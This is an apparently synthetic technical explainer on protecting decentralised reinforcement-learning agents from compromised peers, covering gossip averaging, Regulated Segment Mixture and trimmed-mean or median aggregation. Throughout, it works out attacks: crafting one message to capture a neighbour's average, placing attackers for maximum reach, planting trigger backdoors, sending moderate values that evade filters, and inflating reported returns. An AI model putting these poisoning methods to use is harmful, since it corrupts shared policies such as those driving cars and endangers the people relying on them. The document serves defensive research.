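# Selective policy mixing and robust gossip aggregation as defences against a compromised peer

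## What agents share and what a compromised peer can do

Decentralised reinforcement learning trains several agents at once without a central server. Each agent, which may be a vehicle, a drone or a program in a simulator, learns from its own experience and from time to time copies part of what its neighbours have learned. Copying speeds up learning, but it also lets a faulty, hijacked or wrongly trained agent directly influence the others. Two families of defence try to limit this influence. In selective mixing, an agent moves towards received parameters only if a test predicts that doing so will increase its reward. In robust aggregation, an agent combines its neighbours' parameters using a rule, such as the trimmed mean or the coordinate-wise median, that limits the effect of a few extreme inputs.

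### Policies and local learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It aims for a high return, which is the sum of its rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. In *Communication-Efficient Cooperative Multi-Agent PPO via Regulated Segment Mixture in Internet of Vehicles* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the agents are automated cars, and the state includes the speeds and positions of nearby vehicles.

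An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Here it is a neural network that turns a state into a probability for each possible action. The network's parameters θ, a long list of numbers, completely determine how it does this, so two agents whose networks have the same shape can swap or average their policies entry by entry.

To learn locally, the agent runs its policy for a while and records what happened. It then adjusts θ so that actions that turned out better than expected become more probable. A second network, the critic, supplies this expectation by estimating how much reward will follow from a given state. Some systems share the critic's parameters as well.

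### One round of gossip

Gossip is the repeated exchange and combination of parameters between neighbours. A round has three steps: each agent trains, sends its parameters to its neighbours, and replaces its own parameters by a weighted average of what it holds and what it has received:

θᵢ ← Σⱼ wᵢⱼ θⱼ

The weights wᵢⱼ are nonnegative, sum to one for each receiver i, and are zero for any agent j that does not send to i.

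In an example with invented numbers, three agents form a line, A–B–C, so A and C never communicate directly. Each policy has a single parameter that starts at 3; a real network repeats the same arithmetic for every entry of θ. Local training moves A to 2, B to 4 and C to 6. Each agent then averages its own value with its neighbours' values, using equal weights. A computes (2 + 4)/2 = 3, B computes (2 + 4 + 6)/3 = 4, and C computes (4 + 6)/2 = 5. A further exchange without training gives 3.5, 4 and 4.5. The gap between A and C has shrunk from 4 to 2 to 1, and all three values approach 4. B has more influence on that limit because it has two neighbours. Its weight is 3/7, while A and C have 2/7 each.

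An early case of agents sharing policies in this way is the gossip-based actor-learner architecture, or GALA, of 2019. In *Gossip-based Actor-Learner Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Assran, Romoff and colleagues arranged agents in a ring, aiming for speed and stability. Each agent makes a learning update, broadcasts its policy and critic parameters, and takes the equal-weight average once it has a message from every peer that sends to it. On six Atari games, after 40 million steps, the best gossiping policy scored 690 on Breakout against 495 for A2C, the synchronised method they started from, and about the same as A2C on the other five. They also proved that the agents stay close together. If the network remains connected and message delays are bounded, every agent's parameters lie within a ball around the group's average, with a radius proportional to the learning rate and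 to the largest local update. The measured spread came close to that bound. The theorem puts no condition on where the average goes, so it doesn't show that the group is safe from a bad member, which the other agents can follow while staying just as close together.

Averaging parameters does not average behaviour either. Swapping two hidden units of a network, together with their connections, changes θ but leaves the policy's actions exactly the same, yet the average of the two versions may act like neither. Averaging with an honest neighbour can therefore still make a policy worse. Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Communication-Efficient Soft Actor-Critic Policy Collaboration via Regulated Segment Mixture*, object to plain averaging for a related reason, which is that it does not check whether the mixed policy will achieve a higher return than the old one.

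### Why agents send segments

Sending a whole network takes a lot of bandwidth. Hu, Jiang and Wang (2019), in *Decentralized Federated Learning*, cite 1,360 megabytes for an update of the language model BERT-Large, sent over links between distant machines that are far slower than those inside a data centre. They proposed segmented gossip, in which an agent divides its parameter list into S non-overlapping blocks, requests each block from a different peer, and assembles the responses into one complete model. The agent still downloads one model's worth of data, but over S links in parallel.

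The assembled model also includes recent learning from S peers instead of one. Because agents in such systems train for a long time between exchanges, and the information they share becomes outdated, Hu and colleagues let each agent repeat the procedure R times to collect R assembled models, which takes S × R blocks of traffic.

Yu and colleagues applied segmentation to reinforcement learning in their work on cars. If each of N agents sends a policy of size v to every other agent, the total traffic per round is N(N − 1)v. If each agent instead assembles one copy from segments, the total is Nv. For ten cars, this reduces traffic from 90v to 10v. In *Mosaic Learning*, Biswas, Frey and colleagues (2026) kept traffic per round constant and measured accuracy up to 12 percentage points higher than that of a strong unsegmented method, in supervised tasks where the agents' data differed widely. They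 sent different segments along different random routes, which spread information better.

Protecting recipients from a compromised peer's blocks was not the motive. Biswas and colleagues list privacy among the benefits that earlier authors had found, but this protects only the sender, by preventing any single recipient from seeing its full model.

### What a compromised peer may be after

A peer counts as compromised when its messages can no longer be trusted. The reason for the distrust affects which tests will notice it.

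A random fault, such as a failed sensor or a stalled process, can make a peer send garbage, old parameters or nothing, with no attacker involved. A GALA agent averages only after receiving messages from every peer that sends to it, so if one peer goes silent, its neighbour trains alone. In the variant where agents wait for late messages, the neighbour stops altogether.

A saboteur wants the team to perform badly. In *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) tested a crude form of sabotage on networks of 50 image classifiers that averaged their models without any filter. Five randomly placed attackers added the same vector to everything they sent. The vector had 64 times the magnitude of the attacker's own initial model, so anyone who inspected the messages would have noticed the attack. After 30 rounds, the honest agents had lost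 between 13 and 20 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the shape of the network.

A subtler attacker plants a backdoor, which makes the policy respond harmfully to a rare situation called the trigger. In a second attack by Gabrielli and Tolomei, the compromised peers added a white square of three by three pixels to a fifth of their training images and labelled those images as the digit 0. They otherwise trained as the honest agents did. A driving policy with a similar backdoor would drive well until a certain sticker came into view. A peer that plants a backdoor can send parameters that look ordinary and perform well on ordinary tests.

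Finally, the peer may share in good faith what it has learned from a faulty reward. For example, someone may have set up one car with a reward for speed but no penalty for following too closely. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied a system where agents exchange critics and models of the team's average reward but keep their policies to themselves. They proved that a single agent that learns from its own reward and ignores everyone else's messages brings all the other critics and reward models into line with its own. The other agents then use these to improve their policies, so the whole network ends up maximising that one agent's objective. The proof assumes linear critics and reward models and exactly one such agent, so it does not carry over directly to deep networks. The mechanism should still concern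 anyone who shares critics, because agents use critics to judge their policies.

If honest agents may have objectives of any kind, the others cannot detect a peer with the wrong objective from its messages. Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, consider agents that jointly minimise the sum of their private cost functions. An adversary that wants the group to settle on some value x̄ picks a cost function whose slope at x̄ exactly cancels the slopes of all the others, and then follows the protocol faithfully. No observer can tell it from an honest participant that was assigned the same function. Any algorithm that always finds the true optimum when everyone is honest must therefore settle on x̄. This argument holds only if agents may have any private objective. Where all agents are supposed to share one known reward, an agent can test a received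 policy against that reward, as selective mixing does.

Researchers usually cover all of these cases with one worst-case model, the Byzantine peer. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) assumes that Byzantine peers know everything, collude, and may send different values to different neighbours. A guarantee against them also holds for faulty, malicious and misguided peers, but only for the quantity it bounds. That quantity is usually a distance between parameter vectors, which is a poor measure of the harm from a backdoor.

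### Bad parameters and bad actions

A hijacked car can send its neighbours a poisoned policy or brake hard in front of them. Filters on parameters address only the poisoned policy, because braking does its damage without any message. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, consider only harmful actions. In their threat model, a hidden group of compromised agents sees the team's planned joint action and replaces its own part just before execution. They point out that screening messages cannot undo the effect of an action already taken. They also prove that a team seeing only its plans, the rewards and the resulting states cannot in general certify how well it would do against the worst replacement, because the attackers may not have used their most harmful actions while the team was learning.

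The two channels can also interact, because honest agents learn from the states they visit and a badly behaved neighbour changes those states. Cars that train behind an erratic driver may learn to keep far too much distance, even if their data is accurate and none of the parameters they received were corrupted.

### How one neighbour captures an average

Plain averaging offers no resistance to a bad input, and a few lines of algebra show why. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, gave the argument for workers that send learning updates to a central server, and it applies without change to an agent that combines parameters from its neighbours. Let the receiver compute

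F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

from n vectors with fixed non-zero weights. The last sender wants the result to equal a vector U of its choice. It sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

Substituting this into the first line cancels every honest term and gives F = U. Reducing the sender's weight does not prevent this, because the sender divides by that weight and sends a larger vector. Only a weight of zero would prevent it, and the receiver would have to know whom to exclude.

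In the earlier example of the line A–B–C, A is at 2 and B is at 4 after the first training step. If C is compromised, it can move B to 100 by sending 294, because B computes (2 + 4 + 294)/3 = 100. C doesn't need perfect knowledge to get close. It does not communicate with A, but if it guesses that A's value is 3, it sends 293, which puts B at 99.67.

A still has a value of 3 at the end of that round. In the next, it averages with B and its value rises to (3 + 100)/2 = 51.5, although it has never received a message from C. B gives C's message a weight of 1/3 and A gives B's a weight of 1/2, so one sixth of whatever C adds reaches A after two rounds. C added 288 to its honest value of 6, so A ended up 48 above the 3.5 it would otherwise have held.

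Gabrielli and Tolomei turn this bookkeeping into a general formula. Let W be the table of weights. The entry of Wᵗ in row i and column k is the share of agent k's message that reaches agent i after exactly t rounds, along all routes together. Sum these shares over the compromised agents and over all rounds up to T, average over the honest agents, and the result measures how exposed the honest part of the network is:

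exposure = (1/|H|) Σᵢ∈H Σₖ∈B Σₜ₌₁..T (Wᵗ)ᵢₖ

where H is the set of honest agents and B the compromised ones. The formula leaves out what honest training does to the error along the way, and it holds strictly only for plain averaging. It is useful even so. In their backdoor experiment on a network with a few highly connected hubs, honest agents misread 19.7% of triggered images when the five attackers sat at random positions, and 59.5% when a search over this exposure score had placed them. Honest agents with no compromised neighbour acquired the backdoor too, from honest intermediaries, though on a ring the effect faded after some hops.

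An attacker also does not need large numbers. Suppose that C sends 10 in every round, whatever it receives. If A and B do no further training, their distance from 10 shrinks by a sixth per round after the first exchange, and after ten rounds A is at 8.64 and B at 9.10. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove more generally that, in single-number problems with convex costs, all honest nodes converge to the value sent by a stubborn node like C if a chain of links leads from it to each of them and the learning steps shrink towards zero. Agents that keep learning at a steady rate will pull back somewhat. But a moderate false value sent every round is as effective as an extreme one, and a filter that removes only extreme outliers may never remove it.

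### Three measures of protection

To say that a defence "protects" honest agents can mean at least three things, each of which one can measure:

1. How far do honest policies move because of the compromised peers?
2. How much reward do honest agents lose?
3. Do honest agents acquire the harmful behaviour?

To measure movement, Gabrielli and Tolomei train twice from the same starting point, with the same data and random numbers, once with attackers and once without, and average the distance between each honest agent's two parameter vectors. Reinforcement learning makes this comparison noisier, since a tiny change of policy leads to different states and so to different training data. Comparing pairs of clean runs with different random numbers would show how much drift to expect without an attack. Theorists prefer a criterion that depends only on the exchange. Gaucher and colleagues call a method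 robust if the exchange reduces the honest agents' average squared distance from their original mean. In the example, the honest values 2 and 4 have mean 3 and an average squared distance of 1 from it. C's message of 294 raises that average to 4,704.5.

Reward loss is the difference in return between the clean run and the attacked one. The harmful behaviour needs a separate test, which puts honest agents in the trigger situation and compares how often they respond as the attacker intended with the rate for agents that never met an attacker. The tester must know the trigger, which is the case in an experiment but rarely in deployment.

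A defence may pass one of these tests and fail another. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023) reports that attackers at a well-chosen 5% of positions implanted a backdoor with high success without reducing the models' accuracy, so the attack would not have shown up on the second measure. A model can also be close to the receiver's own and still carry a backdoor. Gabrielli and Tolomei tested BALANCE, a filter that accepts a neighbour's model only if it is close enough to the receiver's, with 4 attackers among 20 agents. With the attackers where BALANCE's designers had put them, the backdoor worked on 39.2% of triggered images in a random network and 16.0% in a ring. Better-placed attackers raised these figures to 99.8% and 82.4%. In some cases the filter did worse than plain averaging, probably because it gave more influence to the malicious models that stayed inside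 the threshold. These results are for image classifiers, and policies may behave differently, but the filter's rule is not specific to images.

A large drift can also be harmless. Swapping two hidden units in a policy, along with their weights, changes its parameters a lot but leaves its behaviour the same, so a large drift justifies a closer look but doesn't prove damage.

Measured reward loss also depends on which reward signal is used. In the network that Figura and colleagues analyse, the honest agents learn the adversary's reward model from one another and score well on it. An evaluator therefore needs a reward signal that no peer can alter. It also needs results for each agent, because a mean over all honest agents can look acceptable while one of them has failed completely. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (2026) warns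 that a peer may send different updates to different neighbours to create performance gaps across the network.

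## Mixing only the segments that promise improvement

In Regulated Segment Mixture (RSM), an agent first estimates whether the parameters it receives would earn it more reward. This estimate determines the sender's share of the result, and if the agent expects no improvement, it leaves its policy unchanged. Plain averaging gives each sender a fixed share, whatever it sends. Yu and colleagues introduced RSM for agents that learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each policy update small. They then adapted it to soft actor-critic, which also rewards an agent for varying its actions and learns from a large store of past experience. They wanted to save bandwidth and to stop honest but badly matched policies from degrading one another. Whether the same test stops a compromised peer depends on what it measures.

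### From request to step

In the soft actor-critic version, an agent mixes after every eight policy updates. It first collects S equal segments by the segmented gossip of Hu and colleagues, picking a different neighbour at random for each, and joins them into a trial policy, the reference policy:

θ̃ = (segment 1 from neighbour j₁, segment 2 from neighbour j₂, …, segment S from neighbour j_S)

None of its parameters come from the agent itself, and when S is larger than one, probably nobody has ever run it.

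Next, the agent estimates the policy advantage of θ̃ from its own recorded experience and its own critic. If the estimate is zero or negative, it throws the reference policy away. If the estimate is positive, it moves part of the way towards it:

θ_mix = θ + ζ(θ̃ − θ)

A step size ζ of 0 would leave the policy unchanged, and a ζ of 1 would replace it completely. The agent repeats the procedure R times per round with fresh segments, testing each new reference policy against the policy produced by the previous step. Yu and colleagues also suggest mixing in only the reference policy with the highest advantage.

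The test produces a single number for the assembled policy, not one for each segment or sender. Suppose for simplicity that the segments' contributions to the advantage add up, that three honest segments together add 0.5, and that a fourth from a compromised peer subtracts 0.3. The total is 0.2, so the agent accepts the policy and moves towards all four segments by the same fraction ζ. If the fourth subtracts 0.6 instead, the total is negative, so the agent discards the three useful segments along with the bad one and cannot tell which neighbour was responsible. The algorithm keeps no record of senders, so the same peer may supply a segment in the next round.

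An agent could easily keep such a record. For each pair of vehicles in their traffic simulation, Yu and colleagues plotted how often one received segments from the other and how often mixing followed. The successes were spread unevenly across the pairs. Since an agent picks its senders at random, it could look for a neighbour whose segments appear unusually often in rejected policies, though the published algorithm does not do this.

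Yu and colleagues have agents share their policies but not their critics, because a critic affects actions less directly and leaving it out saves bandwidth. This choice also helps against attack, since a peer cannot overwrite the critic an agent uses to test its policies. It prevents what happened in the system of Figura and colleagues, where one agent's messages pulled all the other agents' critics into line with its own.

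### What the policy advantage measures

Let Q(s, a) be an agent's expected return from taking action a in state s and then following its current policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car's current policy is to brake or accelerate with equal probability. In one state, braking is worth 10 and accelerating 8, so the current policy is worth 9. A reference policy that brakes with probability 0.8 is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6, a gain of 0.6. In a second state, braking is worth 6 and accelerating 8, so the current policy is worth 7 and the reference policy 6.4, a loss of 0.6. If the car visits the first state twice as often as the second, the average gain is (2 × 0.6 − 0.6)/3 = 0.2, so the reference policy passes a test based on average gain.

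The general formula adds up these gains over all states:

A = Σₛ d(s) { Σₐ [π̃(a|s) − π(a|s)] Q(s, a) + α[H̃(s) − H(s)] }

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent's own policy chooses action a in state s, and π̃(a|s) is the same probability for the reference policy. The weight d(s) measures how often the agent's own policy visits s, with a visit t steps ahead weighted by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below one. H(s) and H̃(s) are the entropies of the two policies in state s, which measure how random their choices are, and the temperature α sets how much the agent values randomness. The PPO version's test has no entropy term, which is equivalent to setting α to zero.

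Because d(s) counts visits under the agent's own policy, a state that the agent rarely visits has little effect on A. A reference policy may act disastrously there and still pass, as a backdoored policy would. The entropy term creates a smaller weakness. A policy that chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33, against 0.69 for one that chooses them with equal probability. With α = 0.2, the equal-probability policy earns an extra bonus of about 0.07 per visit, so it passes whenever it reduces the agent's return by less than that.

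An agent can't sum over all states, so it estimates A from M recorded state–action pairs. The soft actor-critic version draws 50 of them from a store of up to 100,000 and computes

Â = average of { [π̃(a|s) − π(a|s)] / π_rec(a|s) × Q̂(s, a) + α[H̃(s) − H(s)] }

where π_rec(a|s) is the probability with which the agent chose that action at the time, and Q̂ is the lower of the estimates from two critics. Dividing by π_rec corrects for the fact that an older policy chose the recorded actions. It doesn't correct for the older policy having visited different states. The critics also know little about actions that the agent has seldom tried, and those may be just the ones that a strange reference policy prefers.

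With only 50 samples, this formula gives a noisy estimate. In the car example, each sample from the first state contributes either 6 or −4.8, and each from the second contributes either 3.6 or −4.8. The true average is only 0.2, while the standard error is about 0.7. The agent would therefore wrongly reject this helpful policy about 39% of the time, and it would accept a policy with a true average of −0.2 and a similar spread just as often.

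Most of that noise comes from using Q̂ without first subtracting the value of the state. After the subtraction, only the difference between actions remains, so every sample in the example contributes exactly 0.6 or −0.6, and the error rate falls below 1%. The PPO version does something close to this, using 200 samples and multiplying by the one-step advantage, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state minus the value of the current one. Anyone who relies on the test for protection should subtract the state's value and draw far more than 50 samples.

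### How far the agent may move

A positive advantage does not justify jumping all the way to the reference policy, because a changed policy leads the agent into different states. Yu and colleagues adapt a guarantee from conservative policy iteration, a method of 2002 for improving a policy in safe steps. It concerns an agent that mixes behaviour, following the reference policy with probability β at each step and its own policy otherwise:

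π_mix(a|s) = (1 − β) π(a|s) + β π̃(a|s)

For such a mixture they prove that

η(π_mix) − η(π) ≥ βA − Cβ², with C = 2εγ/(1 − γ)²

where η is the expected return, including the entropy bonus, and ε is the largest gain or loss that the reference policy would bring in any single state. The term βA is what the agent would gain if it went on visiting the same states. The term Cβ² allows for the worst that could happen in the new ones. (The full bound also contains a term that is never negative, which they drop.)

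The right-hand side is positive if A > 0 and β < A/C. The guaranteed gain is largest at β = A/(2C), half that limit, where it equals A²/(4C), and it falls to zero at the limit. The published algorithm sets the step β slightly below the limit, so its guaranteed gain is almost zero. Half the limit would be a better choice for anyone who wants the guarantee.

The limit on β is also very low. The soft actor-critic experiments use γ = 0.99, so (1 − γ)² is 0.0001 and C is 19,800ε. The discounted visits d(s) add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so A cannot exceed 100ε. Even if the reference policy has the greatest possible gain in every state, β is therefore limited to 100/19,800, or about 0.5%. If the average gain is a tenth of ε, the limit is 0.05%. The PPO experiments use γ = 0.9, which reduces C to 180ε and raises the highest possible limit to 5.6%.

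Agents mix parameters, however, and θ_mix does not correspond to any particular β. Yu and colleagues therefore put a measure of changed behaviour in its place. The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities move apart. They replace β by the square root of this divergence, taken in the state where it is largest, and require

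√KL(π‖π_mix) < A/C

For a small change of parameters,

KL ≈ ½ ζ² ΔᵀFΔ, with Δ = θ̃ − θ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly small changes in the parameters alter the probabilities of actions. Squaring the condition and inserting the approximation gives ½ζ²ΔᵀFΔ < (A/C)², and hence

ζ < (A/C) √(2 / ΔᵀFΔ)

The printed theorems differ from this result, which has (A/C)² under the root. The soft actor-critic version has A/C there instead, and the PPO version has √(A/C). Both changes loosen the limit, because A/C is much smaller than one. The table shows how far each formula lets an agent shift the probability of an action it now takes half the time, for A/C = 1/198, the best case at γ = 0.99.

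| Source of the limit | Limit on ζ | Largest shift from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation above | √(2(A/C)² / ΔᵀFΔ) | 0.4 percentage points |
| Soft actor-critic version | √(2(A/C) / ΔᵀFΔ) | 5 percentage points |
| PPO version | √(2(A/C)^½ / ΔᵀFΔ) | 18 percentage points |

A second error partly offsets the effect of the missing square. In the theorem, A is a discounted total over all future visits, but the estimate Â is an average per sample, which is 100 times smaller at γ = 0.99. Inserting Â into the soft actor-critic formula makes the step 1.4 times too long when the average gain equals ε, and 4.5 times too long when the gain is a tenth of ε. If the code follows the paper, the agents probably still took longer steps than the proof allows.

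Even with a wrong exponent, the limit prevents a peer from moving the receiver further by sending more distant parameters, unless those parameters also raise the reference policy's estimated advantage. Under plain averaging, parameters a hundred times as far away move the receiver a hundred times as far. Under the limit, the same change multiplies ΔᵀFΔ by 10,000 and divides ζ by 100, so the move ζΔ stays the same if the estimated advantage does.

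The limit slows an attacker but does not cap how far it can eventually shift a policy. At the strict limit for A/C = 1/198, about 220 accepted steps in the same direction would raise an action's probability from one half to nearly one. In one highway simulation, Yu and colleagues counted 22,661 accepted reference policies for 13 vehicles, or more than 1,700 each. The defence against a patient attacker is the requirement that each step look beneficial.

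### Better behaviour, worse parameters

The proof has a more serious gap than a lost exponent. It shows that mixing in a little of a better policy's behaviour helps, but the algorithm mixes in a little of its parameters, which can make the agent worse. In an invented example, a network with two parameters, u and v, picks the better of two actions with probability 1/(1 + e^(−uv)). The agent has u = 1 and v = 1 and picks the better action 73% of the time. The reference policy has u = −2 and v = −1 and picks it 88% of the time, so its advantage is positive. A step of ζ = 0.1 takes the agent to u = 0.7 and v = 0.8, where the probability falls to 64%. Any step with ζ below 5/6 leaves the agent worse off.

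Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of mixing are not equivalent, and they use the Fisher matrix to relate them. But the matrix measures only how much behaviour changes, not whether the change is an improvement.

Honest agents may seldom run into this problem. If they start from the same parameters and mix often, they stay close together, and over short distances a better policy usually lies in a direction that improves reward. A compromised peer, however, need not stay close. An agent can guard against the problem with little extra work by estimating the advantage of θ_mix itself and adopting θ_mix only if that estimate is also positive. The sampling noise described above would also affect this second test.

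The experiments rely on several further approximations to the theorem. The KL condition applies to the state where behaviour changes most, but F averages over states, so a change confined to a few rare states adds little to ΔᵀFΔ and hardly restrains the step. The constant ε is also a maximum over all states, which no agent can observe. In the PPO version, Yu and colleagues set it to the largest one-step advantage of the agent's own policy, a value that does not depend on how extreme the reference policy is.

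The size of the Fisher matrix is also a practical problem, since a network with a million parameters has a matrix with a trillion entries. In the October 2024 version of the soft actor-critic paper, Yu and colleagues approximate the matrix from the average gradient of a batch of 50 samples, and they write that they are still investigating the effect. Under the agent's own policy, the gradients of log π(a|s) average to zero, as their own proof uses. Averaging 50 independent gradients before squaring therefore gives, on average, one fiftieth of the correct value, which makes the permitted step about seven times too long.

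The shortcut is also unnecessary, since the step limit depends only on ΔᵀFΔ. This equals the average of (g·Δ)², where g is the gradient of log π(a|s) for one sample. An agent can compute it from 50 gradients without building the matrix F.

### Results in simulated traffic

All the published evidence for RSM comes from simulated cars. Yu and colleagues tested the PPO version on "Figure Eight", a one-way track that crosses itself, with nine learning vehicles and five that imitate human drivers. The reward depends on how close all 14 come to a desired speed, and a collision ends the episode. With four segments and two reference policies per round, the vehicles using RSM reached an average reward of 0.2116 over five runs, compared with 0.1934 for vehicles that averaged the reference policies without testing them. The RSM vehicles accepted about 40% of the reference policies. Collecting more reference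 policies sped up learning but barely changed the final reward.

For soft actor-critic, Yu and colleagues added "Merge", a highway with an on-ramp and 13 learning vehicles that could exchange segments within 400 metres. They used four segments and three reference policies per round and again averaged over five runs. The reward was the normalised average speed of all vehicles. According to the October 2024 version of the paper, the vehicles scored 0.661 with selection and 0.482 with plain averaging. With selection, the vehicles accepted about 45% of the reference policies.

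In an earlier version of the same comparison, selection scored 0.666 and plain averaging 0.658, and the vehicles accepted 52%. The advantage of selection grew from about 1% to 37% between versions, almost entirely because the score for averaging fell. The measurement hardly changed, since the earlier version averages over epochs 250 to 300 and the later one over the last five tests, which took place every ten epochs and so cover nearly the same period. Something about the simulations or the baseline probably changed. The 37% figure is a weak basis for choosing the method until somebody repeats the experiment.

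The acceptance rate is weak evidence of whether the test works, because a coin toss would accept half of all reference policies. The comparison with averaging doesn't isolate the test's effect either, because RSM, unlike the baseline, both rejects some reference policies and takes regulated steps towards the rest. Smaller steps alone might account for part of the gain. Separating the two effects would require one run that accepts every reference policy but keeps the step limit, and another that accepts at random at the same rate as RSM.

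The number of segments made no visible difference to the final reward in "Merge". In the earlier version's results, vehicles scored 0.665 with one segment and 0.666 with four or six, a difference well within the variation between runs. With one segment, the whole reference policy comes from one neighbour, so a rejection can be traced to one sender.

Refusing all messages would be the safest defence against a compromised peer, but in these simulations the rewards of vehicles that learned without any exchange varied widely and had still not settled after 300 epochs. Yu and colleagues also moved trained vehicles to a setting in which all 14 cars were learning agents. Vehicles that continued to learn and mix had fewer collisions at first and performed better than those whose policies stayed fixed. This is a reason to keep exchanging parameters after deployment, although doing so keeps open the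 channel that an attacker would use.

The nearest thing to a fault in these experiments is message loss, which Yu and colleagues tested on "Figure Eight" by varying the share of packets that arrived. A loss of less than 40% slowed learning at the beginning but made little difference to the final reward, which is encouraging for cars with poor radio links. The test does not show how the method handles false messages, because a malicious segment contributes parameters chosen for their effect, while a lost segment contributes none.

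Neither version's experiments included a compromised peer. Every vehicle trained honestly for a shared reward, so a reference policy could be bad only because the vehicles had different experience or because its segments happened to combine badly. An attacker who knows the test can search for parameters that pass it.

The simulations also assume that each vehicle knows the speeds of all the others, which it uses to calculate its reward. If real vehicles learned those speeds from one another's messages, a compromised vehicle could falsify them. The critics would then learn from false rewards, and the error would carry over into the advantage test.

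### When the sender supplies the score

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of RSM against a compromised peer, and unfiltered averaging remains in use. In *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), agents that hunt prey together broadcast their policies and adopt the plain average. Their median result was better than that of agents that shared nothing, and their results varied less from run to run. Even for critical infrastructure, where an attack would be serious, *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures* (2026) gives a weighted average of an agent's own and its neighbours' parameters as an example of existing practice.

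Some recent methods restrict what an agent adopts from its peers. *Goal-Oriented Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Agent Teams* (2025) lets agents mix only with peers that announce the same goal, and recommends giving the peers' average as small a weight as possible so that it does not dominate. This is sensible when peers are honest, but a compromised peer can announce any goal and, as under plain averaging, can compensate for a small weight with a larger deviation. RSM prevents this compensation because its step limit shrinks as distance grows.

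In other methods, agents choose policies by performance but trust the figure each sender reports. In *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (2025), each agent estimates the return of its updated policy and broadcasts the estimate with its parameters. The receiver then randomly adopts one complete set of parameters, its own or a neighbour's, with probabilities that grow exponentially with the reported return. Suppose the receiver and an honest neighbour both report 10, a compromised neighbour reports 20, and the temperature that controls the randomness is 1. The receiver then adopts the compromised neighbour's policy with a probability of 99.99%, so an attacker only has to report a high return and doesn't need to design the parameters carefully.

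*Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems* (Nath, Peridis et al., 2025) combines both kinds of evidence. Its agents work on different tasks and share masks, which are patterns that switch parts of a common, fixed network on or off. An agent that needs help broadcasts a numerical summary of its task and its current performance score. Peers reply with their own, and the agent requests masks only from peers with a similar enough task and a higher score. On 28 navigation tasks, the communicating agents reached a total return of 26.0, compared with 9.6 for agents that learned alone.

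A dishonest peer can easily pass this selection, because the query contains both the task summary it must match and the score it must beat. But the receiver then gives each accepted mask an adjustable weight and tunes the weights by the reward it earns on its own task, so a mask that hurts performance should lose influence. Until then, the harmful mask can have considerable weight. If the receiver's performance is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and it accepts only one mask, Nath and colleagues' starting rule gives that mask a weight of 0.4. The worst-performing agents therefore give the most weight to a policy they have not yet tried. RSM, by contrast, requires a positive estimate from the receiver's own data before any mixing.

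## Combining neighbours' parameters with outlier-resistant rules

Unlike selective mixing, robust aggregation rules don't need a critic or recorded experience to judge what an agent receives. They compare the received values with one another, or with the agent's own, and limit the influence of those that are far away. Researchers designed most of these rules for a central server that combines gradients, which are workers' proposed changes to one shared model. All the workers compute their gradients at the same parameters, and the theory often assumes that their data are alike, so honest gradients differ only by sampling noise. Agents that gossip combine parameters instead, and these may have diverged for legitimate reasons. This difference causes many of the problems with using the rules in gossip.

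### Trimming one coordinate at a time

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each entry of the parameter list separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each entry. The trimmed mean sorts the m values of an entry from smallest to largest, discards the b smallest and the b largest, and averages the rest:

TM = (x₍b+1₎ + x₍b+2₎ + … + x₍m−b₎) / (m − 2b)

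Suppose an agent holds five values for one parameter, including its own. Four are honest, at 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and a compromised peer sends 50. The plain mean is 10.84. With b = 1, the trimmed mean discards 0.9 and 50 and averages the other three, which gives 1.1. The median is also 1.1. If the peer sends −50 instead, the plain mean is −9.16, while both robust rules give 1.0.

The honest mean is 1.05, but the peer can still put the trimmed mean anywhere from 1.0 to 1.1 by sending a value between 0.9 and 1.2. Sending 1.2 has the same effect as sending 50, so a careful attacker has no reason to send anything conspicuous.

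If at most b values are bad, trimming removes every value outside the honest range. At most b values can lie above that range, and the rule removes the b largest. It also removes the b smallest, which covers values below the range. If b is too small, the protection fails abruptly. With a second bad value of 50 and b still at 1, the trimmed mean jumps to 13.3. The median moves only to 1.15, because it doesn't depend on b and works as long as most values are honest.

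Yin and colleagues assume that honest machines draw their data independently from one source. Attackers can then cause an error of order α/√n, where α is the compromised share of machines and n is the number of data points on each. The error falls as n grows because honest machines with more data agree more closely, which limits how far an attacker can shift the result. The guarantee for the trimmed mean also requires extreme gradients to be rare, and the guarantee for the median requires that the distribution of gradients not be too skewed.

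*BRIDGE* (2019) applied the trimmed mean to gossip. In each coordinate, an agent discards the b largest and b smallest of the parameter values it has, averages the rest, and then takes a learning step from the result. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019) describes variants that replace the trimmed mean with the median or other rules designed for a central server. The operator of BRIDGE must fix b before training starts, but the number of compromised neighbours varies greatly from agent to agent, as *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) points out. If b is large enough for the agent with the most compromised neighbours, the others discard honest information unnecessarily. For example, an agent with five values and b = 2 keeps only the median.

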